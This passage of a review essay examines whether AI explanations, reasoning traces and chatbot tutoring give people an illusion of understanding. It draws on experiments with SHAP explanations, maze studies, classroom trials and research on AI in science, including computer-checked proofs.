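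Students who wrote an explanation lowered their ratings of how well they understood ChatGPT, but they were just as willing to submit its text as before. Elsayed and Verheyen had expected willingness to fall too, and at the start, students who felt they understood ChatGPT better were indeed more willing to submit its text. The result resembles Crawford and Ruscio's, in which people who discovered how little they understood a policy continued to support it. However, the students' initial willingness averaged only 2.9 out of 7, which left little room for it to fall.

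The students who read the warning felt that they understood ChatGPT better afterwards. It said that ChatGPT's text might be based on unreliable or non-existent sources, and that software would probably detect it. This is useful, but explains very little about how ChatGPT works. The warning was meant to make students more careful, but it may have given some of them a small illusion of understanding, though nobody tested what they had learned.

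### When an AI system explains another system's charts

Most people find SHAP charts hard to read. A company, or a government office that has to justify its decisions to the public, could ask a chatbot to explain them in plain language. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how people respond to this. They showed 128 people seven charts, each explaining the output of a different system, such as one that predicted heart attacks or one that looked for faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw the charts both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

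With the written explanations, people's agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Results were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check and in an earlier sample of 63 people who read explanations by GPT-4o.

Truss and colleagues did not test actual understanding, and they acknowledge that people may have understood the charts better or only felt that they did. Some real learning seems likely, because the explanations included what the colours of the dots stood for, and the charts mean little without that information. But a person can learn to read a chart about one prediction and still have little idea how the system would treat the next case, which is what Chromik and colleagues tested.

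Trust may also have risen simply because the researchers instructed the chatbot to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. When explaining the circuit-board chart, the chatbot wrote that such charts had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82 per cent. That improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but knowing about it does not help anyone understand how the system works.

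In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether prose explanations of SHAP values help with decisions, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers instead of people. The models received forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with a written explanation, and carried out five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was. In an earlier study, explanations of this kind had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence, but here they did not reliably improve the models' accuracy on any task.

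In one task, the researchers sometimes replaced the explanation with one for a different week's forecast. The AI readers were right 45.0 per cent of the time with no explanation, 47.9 per cent with the correct one and 45.8 per cent with the wrong one, differences that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence out of 5 was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The wrong explanation seems to have raised confidence nearly as much as the correct one, although the evidence that it raised confidence at all is borderline.

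In another task, the researchers replaced the household's past electricity use with implausible figures, such as very low consumption in winter, and asked whether the resulting forecast was reliable. The AI readers recognised 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation but only 15 per cent with one, because the explanations described the strange figures as though they made sense. With explanations, the AI readers also became slightly more likely to call normal forecasts reliable, so the explanations may have made them less suspicious in general.

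Lukassen and colleagues speculate that people would be misled even more. But someone who has paid a heating bill might notice that a household used suspiciously little electricity in January. The experiment is better evidence about how to evaluate explanations than about human illusions. A developer who checks only whether an explanation is clear and coherent could give the highest rating to one that makes its reader worse at spotting a bad forecast.

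### Long explanations and honest doubts

People who use a chatbot often care more about whether to believe its answer than about how it works. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 US residents to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. Most participants had little expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanations.

The participants were generally overconfident about the multiple-choice answers and poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant would have rated the right one higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers would have ranked the right one higher 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore contained information about which answers were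 doubtful, but most of it did not reach the reader.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. The extra text did not help them pick out the right answers. They scored 54 per cent on the same measure with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ease of reading is unlikely to explain the extra confidence, since a long explanation takes more work to read than a short one. The result is closer to the finding that irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying.

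People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt, so the researchers asked what would happen if a model expressed doubt only when doubt was warranted. From the responses they had already collected, they kept those whose wording happened to match the probability the model had assigned to its answer. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers believes developers could train chatbots to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty.

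This result is promising, but it comes from sorting old data. No participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, and people who read "I am not sure" twenty times a day might start to ignore it. The matched wording also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to choose a better one. Outside an experiment, they could have looked up the correct answer.

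People may not be overconfident in current chatbots. The researchers deliberately included many hard questions, and the models got 50 to 63 per cent right. A person who thinks a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time is overconfident if it is right half the time and underconfident if it is right 95 per cent of the time. More accurate models could therefore remove the overconfidence without anyone getting better at spotting the remaining errors.

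### Arguing against the answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for answers that people could not easily check. They asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation, either a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

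| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve their judgement. The table does not support such a sharp contrast. People who saw traces accepted far more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. They also judged as many answers correctly as people who saw two-sided explanations.

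Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By their own figures, false trust was highest among people with no explanation, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent with one-sided arguments, 41.9 per cent with traces and 40.9 per cent with two-sided explanations. They suggest in a footnote that people who saw only the answers knew too little to judge them, which may be true but does not make their claim correct.

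Two-sided explanations are still worth testing further. They were the only kind that led people to accept both more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones. It also makes sense that they would help, since an argument against a wrong answer may contain the flaw that the argument for it leaves out. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of seven percentage points, and the main results were reported without significance tests.

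A less prominent finding is better evidence of an illusion. Participants felt they best understood how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers when they read one-sided arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. They said that 83 per cent of these arguments had helped them understand, compared with only 56.5 per cent of the traces, the text R1 had produced while working on the problem.

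Finding a trace helpful was also only a weak sign that the answer was right, but people relied on it heavily. They accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent of the time when they did not. The reported figures imply that about 55 per cent of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with about 44 per cent of the others.

### Reasoning traces and overestimated scores

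Reasoning traces might also make people overrate their own performance. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) followed up the law-school experiments in which ChatGPT users overestimated their scores. In the new study, 559 people answered ten questions with help from an AI model that got five of them right. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

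All three groups thought they had scored much higher than they did. People who saw only answers scored 6.18 on average and estimated 7.92. Those who saw summaries scored 6.11 and estimated 8.07, and those who saw full traces scored 5.46 and estimated 7.91. The full-trace group overestimated the most because it scored lower than the other groups but gave similar estimates.

This is hard to attribute to the traces, because the third group also used a different model. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used the open model gpt-oss-20b for the full traces. They chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but gpt-oss-20b may still have written less helpful text. Some people also may not have pressed the button.

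The comparison between summaries and bare answers is fairer, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries made people trust the system more and enjoy using it more, but didn't reliably change their scores or how far they overestimated them. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that summaries would make people's estimates more accurate, but found no sign of this. As in the earlier law-school experiments, people estimated the score they achieved with the AI, not what they could do alone.

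### Explanations that are easy to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation should reduce mistakes only if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. A person with a suggestion from an AI system can accept it, check it, or do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort, so if checking takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the suggestion with or without an explanation. Checking often takes that much work when a chatbot explains its answer to a reading-comprehension question, because the person has to read the passage to check the explanation.

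Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, tracing the highlighted route is far quicker than finding the way out alone, and people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Seeing the route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. Further experiments supported the same account. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more money for a correct answer, and when explanations were easier to check. A highlighted route, for instance, is easier to check than written directions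 such as "left, up, right", which the reader has to match to the maze one step at a time.

This could explain why a long reasoning trace often doesn't help readers much. Checking each step may be as hard as solving the problem, so readers are tempted to judge the trace by whether it sounds reasonable. Wrong suggestions in the mazes were also unusually easy to catch, because each came with a visible mistake. A chatbot's argument for a wrong answer may have no such mistake, or only one that an expert would see. Readers who don't know any physics, for example, can't tell that "velocity is conserved" is false.

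The circuit-board inspectors who found more defects could easily check the system's explanation, because the chart highlighted the part of the board that had led the system to suspect a fault. They could look at that part and decide for themselves. Truss and colleagues also mention a study in radiology in which written explanations from a language model improved diagnoses. Both groups had an advantage over most chatbot users, because they already knew what a sound circuit board or a healthy scan looks like.

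For other readers, a source may be easier to check than an argument. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

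## Do AI tools make scientists overrate what they understand?

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, argue that AI puts scientists at risk of being misled about their own subjects, even though they know a lot and check claims for a living. They fear a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less", and think scientists may not notice that they understand less.

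### Four jobs for AI

Messeri and Crockett read recent papers about using AI in research and named four roles that scientists imagine for it: Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter. Suppose researchers want to know why some pensioners become lonely.

| Role | What it would do for the team | Problem it would solve |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Read the existing papers on loneliness and suggest hypotheses | Nobody has time to read them all |
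| Surrogate | Answer questionnaires in place of real pensioners | Participants are slow and expensive to recruit |
| Quant | Find patterns in a very large set of data | The data are too complex for the team to analyse |
| Arbiter | Review the team's paper and predict whether the results would replicate | Human reviewers are overworked and may be biased |

Much of this was still speculative when their article appeared in March 2024, but parts of the Oracle role are now routine. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate.

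Messeri and Crockett think scientists are especially likely to trust AI. In experiments, people trust it more when a task seems objective, requires careful thought or involves a heavy workload, and research usually meets all three conditions. Enthusiasts also describe AI as a tireless colleague who never cherry-picks evidence or favours a friend's paper. People tend to trust AI more outside their own field, where they are least able to spot a result that is too good to be true. Once scientists treat an AI system as a member of their community of knowledge, they may start to count its knowledge as their own, as people do with information they find through search engines.

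### A model that is right 97 per cent of the time

Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that could follow. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth, which they illustrate with a drawing of a scientist who has used a Quant to model a phenomenon called X. The model predicts X with 97 per cent accuracy, and the scientist believes they understand X much better than they do. The percentage is invented and X could be anything, so suppose X is loneliness.

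The team's model predicts which pensioners will say they are lonely, and 97 per cent of its predictions are right. It relies mainly on how long each person's television is on. Lonely people may turn on the television for company. Or people who watch television all day may become lonely because they stop going out. Or bad hips may keep some people at home, where they watch more television and feel lonely. The model could be equally accurate in all three cases, but a charity that wanted to reduce loneliness would need to know which was true. If people were using television for company, persuading them to switch it off might make them lonelier.

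The team has an illusion of understanding if its members think they have learned from the model why pensioners become lonely. They are under no illusion if they only want to know whom to visit and realise that they can't learn more than that from the model. The accurate predictions do not count as the team's own understanding, because the model makes them. If the local bus route closed, the researchers might have no better idea of who would become lonely than they had before using the model.

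Even as a measure of prediction, 97 per cent accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds. If only 3 per cent of the pensioners are lonely, a model that predicts nobody is lonely will be right 97 per cent of the time.

Scientists can also be wrong about how accurate a model is. They should test it on cases it has not seen, but information about the test cases sometimes gets into the training data, an error called data leakage. For example, a team might survey the same pensioners twice, train the model on one survey and test it on the other. The model could then do well by recognising individuals, and fail with anyone new. According to *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have listed 648 papers in 30 fields with data leakage, which made the results look better than they were. This is good evidence that scientists sometimes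 trust a model's score too much. It is weaker evidence of an illusion of understanding, since a scientist could believe an inflated score without thinking that the model explained anything.

### Missing questions and missing people

Scientists have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they think they are considering every hypothesis they could test but are considering only those that AI can help them test. The loneliness team might test hundreds of hypotheses about television, income and phone calls, because it has plenty of data on these, and so feel that its search was thorough. But it might never ask what it is like to outlive all one's friends, which a researcher would have to learn from long conversations.

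Convenient tools have changed scientists' questions before. When social scientists moved more of their studies online, they came to rely more on self-reports and less on observing behavior, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. Messeri and Crockett worry that AI will have a similar effect on a much larger scale and produce a scientific monoculture, in which one set of methods, questions or viewpoints crowds out the others. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Similarly, a field of science that relies on a single tool may repeat that tool's mistakes everywhere.

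The illusion of objectivity is the belief that AI has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. A Surrogate that answers questions as an 85-year-old widow relies on its training data, which may contain more text about such women than by them. Messeri and Crockett compare this with the time when most scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for neutrality. Researchers could recognise that outlook only after people with different backgrounds joined them.

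These two illusions are less like the zipper case than the first one is. A scientist might wrongly think that a Surrogate represents all pensioners, or that the team has tried every hypothesis. These are mistakes about the Surrogate and the team's work, but either could easily lead scientists to overrate how much they know about loneliness, and it would then become an illusion of understanding.

Messeri and Crockett based their argument on other people's experiments and did not measure any of this themselves. The experiments on borrowed understanding mostly tested students or members of the public. Scientists might overrate their understanding less, since reviewers and failed experiments can reveal their mistakes, or more, because they have careers to protect. Messeri and Crockett list whether expertise protects people from such illusions as a question for future research.

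### Would better models help?

Messeri and Crockett expect the risk of illusions of understanding to persist even if AI systems stop making errors. The illusions depend on whom scientists trust, which questions they choose and when they decide they understand something, and improving a model's accuracy does not settle any of these. A more accurate model might even strengthen the illusions if scientists trusted it more.

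The argument is strongest for exploratory breadth. If AI gets better at questions with plenty of data, those questions become easier to answer than others, and scientists who need to publish have a good reason to choose them. The field could then become narrower even if every scientist used AI competently.

The argument is less convincing for explanatory depth. A better model might tell the loneliness team that its data cannot distinguish the three explanations, and suggest following pensioners before and after hip operations. The team would then learn more about loneliness and have a more realistic idea of how much it knew. Scientists might not ask for this advice or take it, but a model that offers it should make the illusion less likely.

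In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly test whether better models suggest a wider range of ideas. They gave 26 AI systems the research puzzles behind recent papers and asked for hypotheses. Then 6,749 of the papers' authors rated ideas based on their own work. Models that didn't reason before answering tended to suggest similar hypotheses, while reasoning models suggested more varied ones.

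However, every AI system proposed null hypotheses, such as "television has no effect on loneliness", less often than the scientists did. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists seldom publish null results, which leaves the models few examples to learn from. Users could ask for null hypotheses, but they have no reason to if they believe they have already seen the full range of hypotheses.

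The scientists also preferred AI ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. So people may narrow the range of research themselves when AI offers them a wide choice.

### Newton's dice

Frank Keil, who helped discover the illusion of explanatory depth, and his coauthors Richard Shiffrin and Stephen Stigler argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists had such illusions long before AI. One of their examples is Isaac Newton. In 1693 the diarist Samuel Pepys asked Newton which of three bets was most likely to win: throwing at least one six with six dice, at least two sixes with twelve dice, or at least three sixes with eighteen dice.

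The chance that six dice show no six is (5/6)^6, or about 33 per cent, so the first bet wins about 67 per cent of the time. The other two win about 62 and 60 per cent of the time. Newton calculated correctly that the first bet was best. He also gave a reason in words, roughly that the player with six dice wins whenever a six comes up, while the player with twelve can throw a six and still lose.

Newton's reasoning sounds convincing but is flawed, because it would apply equally to dice loaded to land on six a quarter of the time. With those dice, the first bet wins about 82 per cent of the time and the second about 84 per cent, so his reasoning would lead to the wrong bet. He apparently didn't realise that his explanation was bad, even though his answer was right.

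Shiffrin and colleagues' main example is linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data, which most scientists learn as students. They discuss a puzzle that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. A school weighs its pupils at the start and end of the year, and neither the boys' average weight nor the girls' has changed. One statistician finds no evidence that the boys' and girls' weights changed differently. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight and concludes that the boys gained more.

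The second statistician has overlooked regression to the mean. Since boys are heavier on average, a boy and a girl who weigh the same are probably light for a boy and heavy for a girl. By the end of the year, the boy's weight will probably have risen towards the boys' average and the girl's fallen towards the girls' average. Shiffrin and colleagues point out that the same method would show boys gaining more even if you read the school's records backwards, from the end of the year to the start. They find this decisive, but respected statisticians have defended the second statistician's conclusion ever since.

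The dispute shows that regression is harder than it looks, but experts who have argued about a puzzle for decades may know that it is hard, so the dispute isn't evidence that they overrate their understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues say that in their experience even sophisticated researchers think they understand regression better than they do, but they did not test anyone. They also sometimes come close to treating every incomplete explanation as an illusion, and by that definition everyone would have illusions.

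Messeri and Crockett accept that scientists confused prediction with explanation before AI, so their disagreement with Shiffrin and colleagues is over how much AI adds. AI could even weaken some illusions, if Shiffrin and colleagues are right to suspect that people recognise the limits of their understanding more readily when a subject looks complex. Nobody expects to understand a model with 175 billion parameters in detail, whereas many scientists think they understand a straight line. But a chatbot that turns a complicated model into three clear paragraphs could hide the complexity that would have made readers cautious.

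### Losing practice

In *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* (2026), a reply to the essay, Nicole Cruz makes two claims that should be considered separately. The first is that language models cannot think. Cruz holds that all thinking depends on logical consistency, and that people stop and reconsider when they notice a contradiction, whereas a language model keeps writing. The second is that people who leave their thinking to language models will get worse at it from lack of practice.

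A proof from 2026 is strong evidence against the first claim. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in a language that lets a computer check every step, so an inconsistent argument would have failed. Cruz also says that language models are less useful for tasks that require high precision or a truly new solution, but this proof required both.

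Cruz could answer that the checking program supplied the consistency, but a checker only rejects bad steps, and somebody or something still has to find the good ones. Human mathematicians also contradict themselves, and they rely on paper, colleagues and referees to catch the contradictions.

Her claim about practice still holds because it concerns what people do rather than what the machine is. A boy whose sister does all his homework gets equally little practice whether she is brilliant or bad at maths, but he has less reason to stop asking her if she is brilliant. More capable AI could therefore make the problem worse. Cruz contrasts language models with calculators, which reduced people's practice at mental arithmetic but follow rules that anyone can look up. Language models take over more demanding kinds of thinking, and it is often unclear where their answers come from. She acknowledges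 that research on their effects is "still very new and preliminary".

A statistician who hasn't done a regression by hand for ten years may know they are rusty. They have an illusion of understanding if they stay as confident as before because they judge themselves by the polished analyses they now produce with AI. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a similar risk from ordinary forgetting, when scientists remember a study's conclusion but forget the reasoning behind it. A published paper or a page of notes can help them feel they still understand it.

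### AI as a source of understanding

Some researchers expect AI to increase scientific understanding. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises an influential proposal by Mario Krenn and colleagues (2022), who distinguish understanding from prediction and describe three ways AI could contribute to understanding. It could act as a "computational microscope" that reveals things scientists could not otherwise see, inspire new ideas, or come to understand things itself. Messeri and Crockett cite the same work for the warning that Oracles can detract from understanding.

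In the first two cases, scientists still have to understand the findings themselves. If a model shows that lonely pensioners watch more television, someone has to find out why. In the third case, scientists could end up with a correct explanation they do not understand, unless the AI could teach it to them.

Other supporters of AI in science have more specific hopes. Wulff (2025) argues that language models could help make cognitive science more integrated and cumulative, as long as they complement human expertise. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind describes AI as a lens for understanding nature, citing protein structure prediction as an example. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, the system that predicts these structures.

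AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape without an experiment. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions almost overnight. If they had mistaken predicted structures for established ones, they might have stopped doing experiments to determine them. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which scientists determined structures experimentally hardly changed. Researchers appear to have used the predictions to help with their experiments.

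This is encouraging but indirect evidence about what scientists believed, because laboratories with expensive equipment and trained staff might have kept going whatever they thought of AlphaFold. Hill and Stein also found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with already known structures. In this case, AI drew scientists towards subjects they had neglected, the opposite of what Messeri and Crockett fear.

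### Has AI made science narrower?

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026). They examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify those that used AI. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together.

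Hao and colleagues measured how much ground a batch of papers covered by finding its centre and calculating the distance to the paper furthest from it. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. The researchers take this as a sign that scientists are crowding around popular problems without building much on each other's work. The availability of data seemed to strongly influence which topics attracted AI.

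Individual scientists appear to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues cannot be sure that AI caused these differences. If it did, scientists may have good personal reasons to make choices that narrow their field.

The paper's summary goes further than its results when it says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so science as a whole could have stayed as broad as before or become broader. Shared vocabulary may also account for some of the difference, because an abstract about earthquakes and one about cancer will look a little more alike if both mention neural networks.

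Most of the AI in the study also predates chatbots, so the study cannot show much about the effects of language models. Bao and colleagues, who share a co-author with Hao's team, looked at a more recent period. They tracked the share of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science whose abstracts contained no null results. That share had been falling, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models, which seems plausible because those models rarely suggested null hypotheses, but the timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

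Even if AI narrows the range of questions scientists study, they have an illusion of exploratory breadth only if they don't notice the narrowing. Researchers can't tell from published papers whether scientists notice. They would need to ask scientists how wide a range of questions their field is studying and compare the answers with a measure of the actual range.

### What scientists say about their own work

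In *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues asked scientists from the United States and Britain about the effects of AI. The 637 respondents said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

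Scientists who report a growing backlog of ideas know that they haven't tested them, although the backlog fits the fear of producing more and understanding less. They also seem fairly wary of AI. Hall reports that among those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. A quarter is an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours a week. The survey does not show whether that was enough to catch the errors.

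Liao and colleagues' study of ChatGPT messages gives some evidence of what scientists do, as well as what they say. On average, scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This somewhat eases Nguyen's worry that people stop asking questions once an answer seems clear. The other answers may have been simple or satisfactory, or the scientists may have checked them elsewhere.

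*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, reports that most of the scientists surveyed said AI was making their field's research agenda broader and more ambitious, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both could be true, since AI can introduce a scientist to methods from other fields and still make the obvious next experiment the easiest one to do. But if about half of scientists are being drawn towards safer projects, some of those who noticed this in their own work may be wrong to assume that their colleagues are being bolder.

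The answers call for some caution because Google sells AI and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. More importantly for the question of illusions, the researchers did not test whether the scientists understood their results, or ask them to predict their scores on such a test.

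Researchers could run that test by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. They could give two groups of scientists the same data on loneliness and let only one group use AI. Everyone would rate their understanding, write an explanation without help, and predict what would happen if, for example, the pensioners got free bus passes. If the AI group rated their understanding higher but gave no better explanations or predictions, the result would supply the measurement that Messeri and Crockett's argument lacks.

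### Proofs before understanding

Hall quotes Codreanu on how checking differs between fields. A laboratory has to make and test a protein to find out whether a prediction about its function is right, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules. Mathematicians can therefore be certain that a result is true before anyone understands why.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

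A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too. At the same speed, a person could read it in about 21 hours. Cutting the proof to less than a two-hundredth of its original length gave mathematicians a much better chance of finding the main ideas, though it did not make the theorem more certain in principle. Reading every line would still not be enough to understand the proof, just as following every move of a chess game is not enough to understand why the winner won.

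Philosophers call a proof "non-surveyable" when it is too long for a person to check, and Shiffrin and colleagues describe the validity of such proofs as controversial. With the Riemann hypothesis, the computer checks settle whether the proof is valid, but not how well anyone understands it. Someone who has been told that a proof runs to 17 million lines is unlikely to feel that they have grasped it. Mathematicians were far more certain of the proof than their understanding of it alone could justify, but they had no reason to overrate that understanding, so there was no illusion.

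A short proof can leave the same gap. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. The conjecture was that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

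To check this counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematician calculates the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then shows that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Anyone who does the calculation knows that the conjecture is false, but they may still have no idea why this map works or how they could have come up with it.

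"Digestion" is a good word for the work that remains after a check like this. The word implies that mathematicians can have a correct answer before they understand it. This is easier to see in mathematics than in most sciences, because a proof checker shows only that the steps are valid and doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The loneliness team's model, by contrast, might come with a fluent paragraph about television and isolation, which its users could mistake for the real explanation.

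Mathematicians could still come to overrate their understanding later. Someone might ask a chatbot for a two-page explanation of the Riemann proof, follow it easily, and wrongly conclude that they understand the argument. The computer checks would not reveal this mistake, because they test only the proof. The reader could check their own understanding by trying to apply the proof's main idea to a problem that the explanation did not mention.

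## Which ways of using AI build real understanding?

A chatbot that explains how a zipper works can also ask its user to explain it back, point out that they forgot the wedge, and set a new problem. Textbooks can't do this, and most students can't afford a private tutor. AI might therefore correct illusions of understanding as well as cause them. Researchers can find out by testing what people can do afterwards without AI, because their scores with it may reflect little of their own understanding.

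In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three rounds and could ask an AI for help only in the second. Those who asked for help did better in that round than in the third, so their second-round results overstated how well they could solve puzzles alone. In the third round, they got 3.42 items right per minute, while people who had never asked for help got 3.86. Those who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with, so this gap does not show that the help held them back.

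### Answers or hints

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known classroom test, a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest had a tutor based on the same model. The researchers instructed the tutor to give hints but never the full solution, and gave it correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

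| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | How students thought they did in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% | |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% | About as well as the books group |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% | Better than the books group |

News reports usually say that the plain chatbot lowered exam results by 17 per cent. That figure is relative to the books group's score. In absolute terms, the drop was about five percentage points.

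Students with the plain chatbot learned less than the books group but thought they had learned as much and done as well in the exam. Unless the books group was underrating itself, this is an illusion of understanding. It is clearer than the one Melumad and Yun found, because their chatbot users knew they had learned less. The tutor's hints prevented the loss of learning but did not make students more realistic. They thought they had done better in the exam than the books group, when they had done about the same. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, even high achievers who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

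Bastani and colleagues concluded that the plain chatbot harmed learning because students copied its answers without working through the problems. The chatbot also made many mistakes. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. If these mistakes had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong, but the researchers found no sign of this. Today's chatbots would make far fewer mistakes in high school mathematics, but that would not stop students from copying.

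Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor both gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the trial can't show how much the hints alone contributed. Other evidence suggests that hints matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But participants chose what to ask for, and those who asked for solutions may have been less interested in learning.

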